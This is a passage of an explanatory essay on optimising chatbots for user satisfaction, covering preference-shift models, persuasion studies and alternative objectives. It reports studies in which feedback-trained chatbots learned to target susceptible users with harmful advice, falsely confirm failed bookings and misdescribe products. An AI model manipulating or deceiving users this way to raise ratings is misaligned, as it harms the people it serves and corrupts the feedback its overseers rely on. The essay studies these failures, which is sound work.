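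The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. This reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. When a profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, the reasoning was that the doctors were wrong. It rarely described the aim as exploiting someone's weakness. This is weak evidence about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers, and the instructions put unusually heavy emphasis on explaining its motives. The favourite-colour experiment is better evidence of a systematic pattern, because the chatbot's behaviour followed the ratings even when the clue was meaningless.

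### How far the result applies to real users

The main objection to the study is that its users were simulated. The researchers instructed the susceptible ones to reward harmful encouragement, and they always did. The experiment therefore shows that a model learns to find and exploit this weakness when it exists, but not how many real people have it. Williams and colleagues accept this, but reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users rate this way. They add in a blog post that the number of such ratings probably matters more than their share. If 2% of a chatbot's 100 million users are susceptible, and only one in a hundred of those ever clicks a rating button, the developer still gets ratings from 20,000 susceptible users.

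That reply is convincing about numbers but less so about how consistently users reward the behaviour. Real people who want permission to drink don't always reward a system for giving it, and some give a thumbs-down the next morning. Such noisy ratings would make the pattern harder to learn, though more data could partly compensate. The reply is strongest for bookings, because a false confirmation would please almost any user until they discovered the error.

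The settings were artificial too. The booking tool never worked, and harmful choices always turned out to be enjoyable. If the tool had worked most of the time, the chatbot would have had less to gain from false confirmations, though still something each time the tool failed. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, and that measuring how often it does would take experiments in real use. They say that training on user feedback reliably led to manipulation in their scenarios, which suggests that it can elsewhere.

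A model with 8 billion parameters is also tiny by current standards. The same kind of harm appeared in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't specific to Llama. Much more capable models might do less harm because their safety training is better, or more because they are better at working out who they are talking to. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

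Evidence from real people covers only parts of the problem. Wen and colleagues showed that training for approval can mislead real evaluators, but these evaluators were paid to judge facts and code, and the models had no information about them as individuals. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots pursuing hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs during ordinary advice conversations, at least in the short term. This work shows that a chatbot with a hidden aim can influence people, but it doesn't show that training on their satisfaction would give a chatbot such an aim. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows that a company can launch a model its users rate too generously, but it doesn't show that the model targeted particular users.

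Williams and colleagues point to a few deaths and crimes that followed conversations with companion chatbots. They note that the best-known cases happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is weak evidence, because companion apps may attract more people who are already in distress.

A direct test would compare a chatbot before and after training on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and look separately at conversations with the users most likely to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues did not run this test for practical and ethical reasons, since it would mean repeatedly giving real people a chatbot that might harm them. A company that already trains on its users' ratings has most of the necessary data. It could have experts check the advice in its highest-rated conversations, then see whether the bad advice is concentrated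 among users who share some trait.

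## When the system changes what users want

A system can also raise its score by changing what users want. A user may then be sincerely and fully satisfied with something she would once have turned down. Asking her more carefully will only confirm that she is satisfied.

### A changed rating and a changed want

Suppose a reader rates a news app's long articles 6 out of 10 and its quizzes 5. The app shows her quizzes for a month, and she then rates articles 3 and quizzes 9.

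If the app had started asking for a high rating after every quiz, perhaps only her reports changed, and she would still pick an article over a quiz when offered both. If she was tired on the day of the second survey, the difference could be noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with moral judgements that vary over time, argues that developers need to know what caused a change before deciding whether an AI system should follow it.

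The hard case is when she really has come to love quizzes. The app has changed her satisfaction itself, so a perfect survey would correctly record a 9.

Articles beat quizzes by 6 to 5 on her first wants, and quizzes beat articles by 9 to 3 on her later ones. An objective that adds up her satisfaction therefore needs a rule for which wants count. Comparing the 9 with the 6 doesn't provide one, because a point may not mean the same to her before and after the change, just as it may not mean the same to two different people. Someone who thinks satisfaction is a pleasant feeling could add up her pleasure in each month instead, but would then have no objection to a system that changed people to make them as easy as possible to please.

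Waiting before asking for a rating doesn't help either, because the system can change what the user values in the meantime. The woman who lost her savings gave the chatbot's praise of her unsound business plan one star two years later. If the chatbot had spent those two years persuading her that she never cared about money and that failure had been good for her, she might have given the praise five stars.

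### Sour grapes and schooling

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) uses the story to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society when their lack of options may have shaped those wants. A utilitarian would say that keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences.

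The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a similar worry about people who live with lasting deprivation. A woman who never had the chance to go to school may not want to go and may say she is content. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes such people as having higher subjective well-being than their circumstances warrant. It distinguishes this broad idea from Elster's, which covers only an unconscious reaction to the frustration of wanting something out of reach. Nussbaum, who wrote about the subject in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), holds that the woman's contentment does not show that her society treats her well.

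AI systems could produce adaptive preferences without anyone planning it. If a chatbot answers badly in Welsh, Welsh speakers may stop wanting to use Welsh with it. Their ratings would then recover even though the chatbot had not improved.

One objection is that worthwhile things, such as education and friendship, also change what people want. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about "transformative experiences", such as having a first child, which change what a person cares about and which she can't fully imagine beforehand. A parent may be glad of a life she would have found unappealing a year earlier, and few people would say her new wants don't count.

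Suppose another reader rates celebrity gossip 6 and history 5, and after a month of reading history he rates them 3 and 9. These are the same numbers as the first reader's, but most people would congratulate him and worry about her.

Perhaps the difference is whether a person would keep a want after learning where it came from. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour once he realised he did so only because he couldn't reach them. The history reader can know exactly how he came to love history and love it no less. The quiz reader might not mind, or she might feel tricked. The test is plausible, but it relies on facts about how the wants arose, which satisfaction scores don't include.

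### A model in which rewards change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned the problem into mathematics. The usual model of reinforcement learning has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

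- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, which include any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how she evaluates things.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T, the probability of each next pair of world state and cognitive state, given the current pair and the system's action.
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ.

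An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. A policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is optimal by the standards of θ if it maximises

E[ Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could come to have. The news app is an example. Suppose that one month of quizzes permanently changes what the reader wants, and that without the app's influence she would keep reading articles. By her first wants, a year of articles is worth 72 and a year of quizzes 60. By her later wants, the year of articles is worth 36 and the year of quizzes 108.

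### Eight rules for whose wants count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table applies each of them to the reader's year.

| Objective | Wants used to score each month | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that month | Quizzes, 104 to 72 | Rewards the system for changing her |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Quizzes, 108 to 72 | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
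| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Articles, 72 to 60 | Locks in her first wants |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Articles, 72 to 60 | Gives no credit for helping her wants improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has that month, but the system must not affect how they develop | Articles | Can forbid almost any action |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, with no planning beyond this month | Articles, 6 to 5 | Performs worse and can still change her |
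| Privileged reward | Those that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide which wants are correct |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Articles | Can forbid almost any action |

ParetoUD, the last of these, is their own proposal. It lets a system act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of wants the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved under one set of wants without becoming worse under another. The app could not show her quizzes, but it could switch to illustrated articles if they scored 7 under her first wants and 4 under her later ones, because plain articles score lower under both.

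The real-time objective resembles recommenders maximising engagement over a long period, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. In the paper's example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories −100, but once he believes them he rates each further exposure +100, so the system's total reward is positive from the third exposure onwards. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases with two sets of wants and a predictable, permanent change from one to the other. If the change raises the average reward the system can get from then on, causing it is always optimal over a long enough period. The reader's first month of quizzes could score −20 instead of 5, and changing what she wants would still give a higher total by the tenth month.

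Standard training on human feedback is closer to the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after it has had its effect on them. Under that objective, even a system that plans only one month ahead would choose quizzes, because the reader would rate the month 9 afterwards.

Planning over shorter periods helps prevent some kinds of influence but not others. Under the real-time objective, the app would choose articles if it planned one month ahead and quizzes if it planned two. But a shorter planning period makes clickbait more attractive, because its drawbacks come later.

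Scoring everything by the person's first wants can also go badly wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. A system scored by his first wants would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. The natural-shifts objective fails in the same way, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition. A system that serves first wants will also help a user who arrives with a bad habit to keep it.

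A better formula is unlikely to settle the matter, as the history reader's case shows. His numbers are identical to hers, so any rule based only on the numbers must treat both readers alike. Rules that lead to quizzes for her lead to history for him, and rules that protect her from quizzes leave him with gossip. The privileged-reward objective can give each reader the better result, but only because a designer has already decided that history is worth wanting. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story in one of their examples while keeping the mathematics the same. Influence that seemed unwelcome in the original story can look desirable in the new one.

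They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children whose wants are changing without any theory of whose wants count. That seems fair, but a friend who helps someone acceptably relies on knowing a great deal about their life, and is not trying to maximise any number.

### Removing the incentive to change people

If nobody can say which wants a system should encourage, designers could at least stop rewarding it for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are one example. Their method gives the system no credit for any benefit it gets by way of the delicate part. It scores an action a by

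E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ]

where U is the total reward, ā is some default action, and Z(ā) is how the delicate part would have developed if the system had taken the default. The system plans as if its action had no effect on the delicate part, even when it does.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way after all. (It doesn't help the person out, since nothing in its reward covers that.)

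Similarly, the news app would score quizzes as if a month of them left the reader's wants unchanged, so it would show her articles. But if a friend got her hooked on quizzes, the app would detect the change and show her quizzes. In this respect, the method is better than always scoring by her original wants.

But a system with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect. If the reader had rated quizzes 6.5 from the start, the app would have shown them because of that rating, and her wants would have shifted just as much. The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in users' tastes without making the recommendations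 noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

Designers would also need a correct diagram of what affects what, and some way to observe users' wants and beliefs. They would have to decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral question. For example, if they treat an interest in history as delicate, they remove the system's incentive to encourage it.

### Wanting to want something

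In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that methods like these ignore whether the user welcomes the change. They propose that the system learn her meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and would presumably be grateful for a recommender that changed this taste.

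People also care how their preferences change. A person may be happy to acquire a taste by reading and trying things, but resent a system that set out to give her the same taste. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender which can predict its effect on a user should ask her first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. Before the month of quizzes, the app could tell each reader that people who do this usually lose interest in long articles, and ask whether to go ahead. If he said yes and she said no, their answers would distinguish the two readers, which none of the formulas could do.

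A user could also consent to only a limited amount of change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. The quiz reader's two ratings moved by 3 and 4 points, or 7 in total. A limit of 2 points a month would spread that change over four months and give her time to notice it. But the same limit would also slow the history reader's change, and the designers would still have to choose the baseline.

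Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around their proposal by changing users' meta-preferences first. They leave open how easy that would be, but they describe meta-preferences as more stable than other preferences. A fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though something like serious illness can change that wish too. Guilt about a pleasure also doesn't settle what the system should do, since a person can feel guilty about enjoying a film without wanting to stop.

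Consent is weakest when the change is largest. If Paul is right, someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what she is agreeing to, and her approval afterwards comes from the person she has become. The quiz reader might likewise refuse at the start of the month and be delighted by the end that the app had ignored her refusal. Designers would then have to decide which meta-preferences count, just as they had to decide which wants count. Still, asking beforehand would identify the many ordinary cases in which people already know they don't want another habit.

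### How far AI systems move people

Much of the early evidence came from simulated recommenders. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a simulation in which recommendations and preferences reinforced each other in a runaway loop. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on records of users' behaviour to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, then penalised shifts outside a range considered safe. They too tested the method on simulated users. These simulations show that a system can have an incentive to change its users. They don't show how much real people change, because the researchers decided how easily the simulated users would change.

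Experiments with real people have mostly measured opinions rather than wants, though many wants depend on opinions. They show that chatbots can be very persuasive when people sit down to discuss a topic with them. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that short conversations before elections moved people's views by almost 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and by up to 10 in Canada and Poland. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested chatbots against elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the chatbots changed more minds.

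People may also be more satisfied with a chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The chatbot argued for the theory with some people and against it with others, and moved belief substantially in both directions. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot more informative and said they trusted AI more. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief, and instructing the chatbot to give only accurate information made it far less able to promote the theories.

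The best evidence on slow, covert influence, however, suggests that its effect is small. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

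The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the strong persuasion reported in studies occurs outside them. Both are good reasons to doubt that chatbots are quietly remaking their users' politics. A change of one percentage point among 100 million users would still mean a million changed answers, but it is far less than the open conversations would suggest.

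The result may not carry over to the news app. A recommender chooses what people see every day, while the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up. The chatbot also argued against what people already believed, but a system that maximised satisfaction would more often push people further in a direction they already liked. In the field experiment on X's feed described earlier, people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced them to even after they switched it off, which hints that recommendations have lasting effects.

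People are also easier to influence when they have no settled view. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four points in the analysis, two approaches were defensible, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this and went along with the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. More than half felt the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. These were choices of method, not lasting wants, but a user may be just as unaware that a system has changed what she wants. Asking her afterwards whether the change was her own would therefore not reveal much.

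## Objectives proposed in place of satisfaction

Researchers and companies have proposed several objectives that might serve users better than their satisfaction at the end of a chat. Some use satisfaction judged later, or what would satisfy users if they knew more. Others replace satisfaction with measured outcomes, written rules or the norms of a role. Another approach is to keep satisfaction as the objective but optimise it less.

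### Satisfaction judged after the outcome

The smallest change is to ask users once they know how things turned out. For a business plan that could take two years, and no developer could decently let thousands of people lose their savings just to collect their ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the outcome instead:

1. A user, or a language model playing one, talks with the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
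2. A language model acting as a "world model" works out what happens next, for example whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
3. The user learns the outcome and only then judges the conversation.
4. Training uses these judgements, called hindsight feedback, as its reward.

Under ordinary feedback, the user has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. The world model can predict the outcome without reading the conversation. Its prediction may be wrong, but the chatbot's claims don't cause the error, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a bad television sound good.

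Liang and colleagues tested hindsight feedback on simulated shoppers who could buy one of three products or none. Only the chatbot was given the products' features, so shoppers had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely described two televisions as having 8K resolution. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and the purchase score.

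They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that hindsight feedback can improve outcomes, though only in a simple setting. The researchers told participants what they needed, and a missing feature is obvious once someone points it out. Training on shopping also made the model less sycophantic on a separate test, but only slightly (its score fell from 0.685 to 0.667).

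The outcome would be much harder to forecast for the woman with the unsound business plan. Suppose she hears praise, and the world model gives her shop a probability f of failing. She rates the praise one star if the simulated shop fails and five if it survives, which averages 5 − 4f. If she hears criticism, she drops the idea, learns nothing more (like the people in the study who bought nothing) and gives three stars. Praise then gets a higher average rating than criticism whenever f is below one half, so a world model that was too optimistic about new shops would reward flattery again. A simulation could still show her how the shop she never opened would have done, which she could not learn by waiting two years.

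Later ratings also help only if the user has noticed the mistake by then. A man hooked on a game might rate it highly every month for years, so long-term satisfaction can reflect addiction as well as benefit. In his talk *Is anything worth maximizing?*, Joe Edelman objects more broadly to choosing by numbers. He argues that if a system picks between two desserts by comparing their scores, its choice is in a sense already made, whereas someone who chooses for reasons also sees the values involved. Collecting the man's ratings for longer would change the game's score but not show why he keeps playing.

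### What users would want if they knew more

Another proposal is to fulfil the wishes a user would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned well and had time to reflect. Philosophers call these idealised preferences. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called "coherent extrapolated volition".

This objective handles the business plan well, because the woman's wish to go ahead rests on a false belief. It needs careful wording, though, because a tourist needs a map that her fully informed self would have no use for. To solve this, the philosopher Peter Railton asked what a person's informed self would want for her uninformed self.

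The larger problem is that nobody can observe the informed user, so the system or its developers must decide which facts are relevant, in what order she would learn them and how long she would reflect. The order could affect what she wants. Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving a safe job to paint. If she spent a week in a studio and then read about artists' incomes, she might be keen to leave. If she read about the incomes first, she might never enjoy the studio. There would then be no single answer to what she would want if informed. A company could also sincerely conclude that its users would want more of its product if they understood it better, and the users could not prove it wrong.

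OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of October 29, 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. The model may raise these points, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But it may not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made, because privately deciding what someone really wants means "risking paternalism or worse". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another of the Spec's examples, in which a user compares job offers. The model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

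OpenAI is in effect asking the model to help the user become better informed, which is more defensible than acting for an imagined user who already is. If a model predicts with 90% accuracy that people who write angry emails would rather not send them, blocking the emails would wrongly stop ten people in every hundred, while asking "Are you sure?" would delay each of them by a few seconds. The model still chooses which facts to mention, but the user can question them, look for others and make up her own mind.

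### Outcomes and well-being

Developers could also measure whether users end up better off and train models on that measure. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every language model provider should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. They would keep ordinary training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge success immediately.

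Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer on any one evening, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating each reply separately would not reveal this. The researchers want the new mode to notice such patterns, slow the conversation down, point out what is happening and ask whether the user would like a different kind of help.

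They describe three kinds of training signal:

- The cheapest is a score for features of each reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features really predict good outcomes.
- A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out.
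- The most expensive is a direct comparison of whole conversations by their results, such as how much people later regretted what they did.

The second signal addresses the problem of working out which of many replies led to a result that arrives months later. Let Φ(s) be the predicted outcome when the conversation has reached point s. Each reply that moves the conversation from s to s′ earns

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

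and the real outcome R arrives at the end, where Φ is set to 0. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.5, falls to 0.4 after one reply and rises to 0.7 after the next. The replies earn −0.1 and +0.3, the end of the conversation costs 0.7, and the total is R − 0.5. Whatever the predictions along the way, the total is always the real outcome minus the starting prediction. The chatbot therefore gets quick feedback but can't raise its total by impressing the predictor. That protection depends on collecting R. A developer who skipped the follow-up and trained on the final prediction would have another proxy to over-optimise.

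Collecting R is the weak point because follow-up surveys are slow and intrusive, and many people won't answer them. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but reply that engagement also shapes people's lives and that no one audits how. That is a good reason to stop relying on engagement, but it doesn't show that well-being surveys are accurate enough to train on.

One instrument suggested for studies is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people how far they agree with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life." This still measures how satisfied people judge themselves to be, but with their lives instead of with an answer. A chatbot could raise someone's score by helping her find better work or by persuading her to expect less of work. More specific outcomes, such as an exam mark or whether a shop is still open after two years, are harder to improve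 through persuasion. But each omits most of what people care about, and a tutor that maximised exam marks could make its pupils miserable.

Facebook tried something similar in 2018, when it changed its ranking to favour meaningful social interactions. The change barely moved users' satisfaction and had no detectable effect on their well-being. The goal was better, but Facebook relied heavily on engagement, in the form of comments and reshares, to judge whether an interaction was meaningful. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that the company's researchers had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage because it did well under the new ranking.

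Anderson and colleagues did not build or test their proposed mode. The trials of personal advice from AI described earlier found no lasting gain in well-being. But those trials tested existing chatbots, so whether training for well-being would do better is still unknown.

### Written standards

Companies can also write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. The October 2026 version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around underlying values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and user satisfaction is not among them.

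Both OpenAI and Anthropic reject engagement as a goal. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes a commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site". In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they do us good and not out of compulsion. The term "non-beneficial" leaves open the hardest judgement, which is deciding which time on the site benefits the user.

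Written standards remove one difficulty, because a rule against flattery stays the same however much users enjoy flattery. According to Infobae, users may ask OpenAI's model to take a particular side, but the model shouldn't infer that request from a guess about what they want to hear. In an example that Mowshowitz quotes, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give him the arguments of both supporters and critics. Mowshowitz comments that stating one's party is not a request for slanted news, although a model optimised for a thumbs-up at any cost would treat it as one.

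The public can also read and criticise a written standard, which is hard to do with a preference model. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and the company changed some parts where they didn't. But people may endorse a rule in a survey and still dislike its results. When their principles and their ratings disagree, the principles seem the better guide to what they would defend on reflection, but that is a judgement the survey can't settle.

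OpenAI gives a good reason not to replace all this with a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". A more intelligent model can work out the right answer in mathematics by itself, but "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" between values. The same applies to "maximise user satisfaction", which more capable models won't make any clearer.

The main weakness of written standards is that models don't always follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI says such gaps can arise because training lags behind the text, teaches something that contradicts it, misses unusual situations, or produces good answers for reasons that don't carry over to new cases. The company tests its models against the Spec and reports broad improvement over time. Those tests measure how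 well a model follows the Spec, which could improve without making users better off.

Training on a written standard also requires a grader, usually another language model, to score responses against it, and those scores are a proxy too. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, grading instructions about social harmony rewarded agreement with users who were wrong. Hard cases, in which good values conflict, are another problem. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

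### The norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI system should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. They propose that it should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should help agree on those standards. They argue that preferences leave out the values and reasons behind people's choices, and that some of those values can't be placed on a single scale.

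They also reinterpret the data that chatbots learn from. When a paid rater marks one answer as more helpful than another, she is usually judging which better does an assistant's job, not which she would enjoy more. If so, developers should tell raters which standard to apply and check that they apply it. This interpretation would help explain why only some groups of raters favour agreement with invalid claims.

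Roles explain many judgements that a satisfaction score gets wrong. A good accountant tells a client that her plan is unsound because that is an accountant's job, even if she would give a higher rating for praise. A good tutor holds back the answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer sets up the model as a tutor for fourteen-year-olds and instructs it to give only hints. When a pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints, though the pupil would presumably be happier with the answer. Roles also limit what a system owes to other people, such as the other side in a negotiation.

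Nobody has settled the norms for new roles, however. An AI companion is partly like a friend, partly like an entertainer and partly like a product, and these roles suggest different responses when a lonely user wants to talk all night. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge, who does what they ask, a collaborator, who thinks with them, and a coach, who challenges them. The right role can also change during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users mentioned mounting distress and lost sleep while the chatbot kept acting as an enthusiastic partner.

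Established norms can be wrong too. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked similar questions in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A medical chatbot that followed the norms of 1961 would have deceived its patients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to help set the standards, which would give patients a say, but somebody then has to decide who takes part and what happens when they disagree.

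### Satisfaction as a warning or a minimum

Developers who choose another objective can still use ratings as a warning sign, leaving them out of the reward and investigating when they drop. Liang and colleagues' shopping study suggests that this works better than training on ratings because ratings are more informative when the system hasn't been trained to raise them. People's immediate ratings rose and fell with how good their purchases were when the chatbot had been trained on hindsight feedback, but the study found no significant link when it had been trained on immediate ratings.

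This kind of alarm detects rudeness, broken code and wrong prices. It misses false beliefs that users are pleased to hold, so developers need another check for those.

Satisfaction can also serve as a constraint. The system maximises some measure of benefit, but only among answers that users would rate above a minimum. Suppose the possible answers about the business plan have these invented scores:

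| Answer | Benefit | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 10 | 2 |
| Kindly worded criticism | 9 | 3.5 |
| Vague remarks | 2 | 4 |
| Praise | −10 | 5 |

Maximising ratings leads to praise, and maximising benefit leads to blunt criticism. If the system maximises benefit subject to a minimum rating of 3, it chooses the kindly worded criticism, which helps the woman almost as much as the blunt version and is much easier to hear. A minimum of 4 leads to vague remarks, and a minimum of 4.5 brings back the praise. The minimum should therefore be low enough that an honest answer can meet it. It also has to apply to each answer separately, because a system that only had to reach an average could flatter some users to make up for being blunt with others.

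A constraint that sets a minimum level of satisfaction removes the reward for pleasing people beyond that level, but the developer still needs a measure of benefit. A developer with a perfect measure of benefit might not need the constraint.

### Optimising mildly

When no better measure exists, a developer can keep the ratings and optimise them less. Jessica Taylor described a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser starts from a set of ordinary actions, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

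Take the imaginary chatbot from earlier, whose users give their highest ratings to the 1% of its answers that are harmful flattery.

| Fraction q that the chatbot picks from | Chance of flattery | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1% | −0.02 |
| Top 50% | 2% | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 1.42 |
| Top 5% | 20% | 1.32 |
| Top 2% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Top 1% | 100% | −2.00 |

Picking from the top tenth gives users most of the available improvement. If an ordinary system does something harmful with probability p, a quantiliser that picks from the top fraction q does it with probability at most p/q, because at worst all the harmful actions fall inside that fraction. With q at 0.1, no harm can become more than ten times as likely. The method's main attraction is that this guarantee holds even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is.

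Mild optimisation protects users against strange new behaviour but does little about common faults, because the guarantee is only as good as the ordinary behaviour it starts from. If a chatbot already praises half of all unsound business plans, and praise always gets the higher rating, a version that picks from the top-rated half of its replies will praise every one of those plans. The protection also weakens over a long conversation. If the chatbot quantilises each reply separately with q at 0.1, a harmful sequence of three replies could become up to a thousand times as common.

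Developers would still have to choose q, and ratings alone would favour 1%, although the best of the values in the table is 10%.

### The charge of paternalism

Each of these proposals allows a system to give users something other than what they would rate most highly. Critics may call this paternalism, which means overriding a person's choices for her own good. The charge can be set out in steps:

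1. People are entitled to make their own decisions about their own lives when they harm nobody else.
2. A user's verdict on an answer is her decision about what serves her.
3. A system that optimises for benefit, well-being or informed wishes will sometimes act against that verdict for her own good.
4. Acting against someone's decision about her own life, for her own good and without her consent, is normally wrong.
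5. So such a system will sometimes wrong its users.

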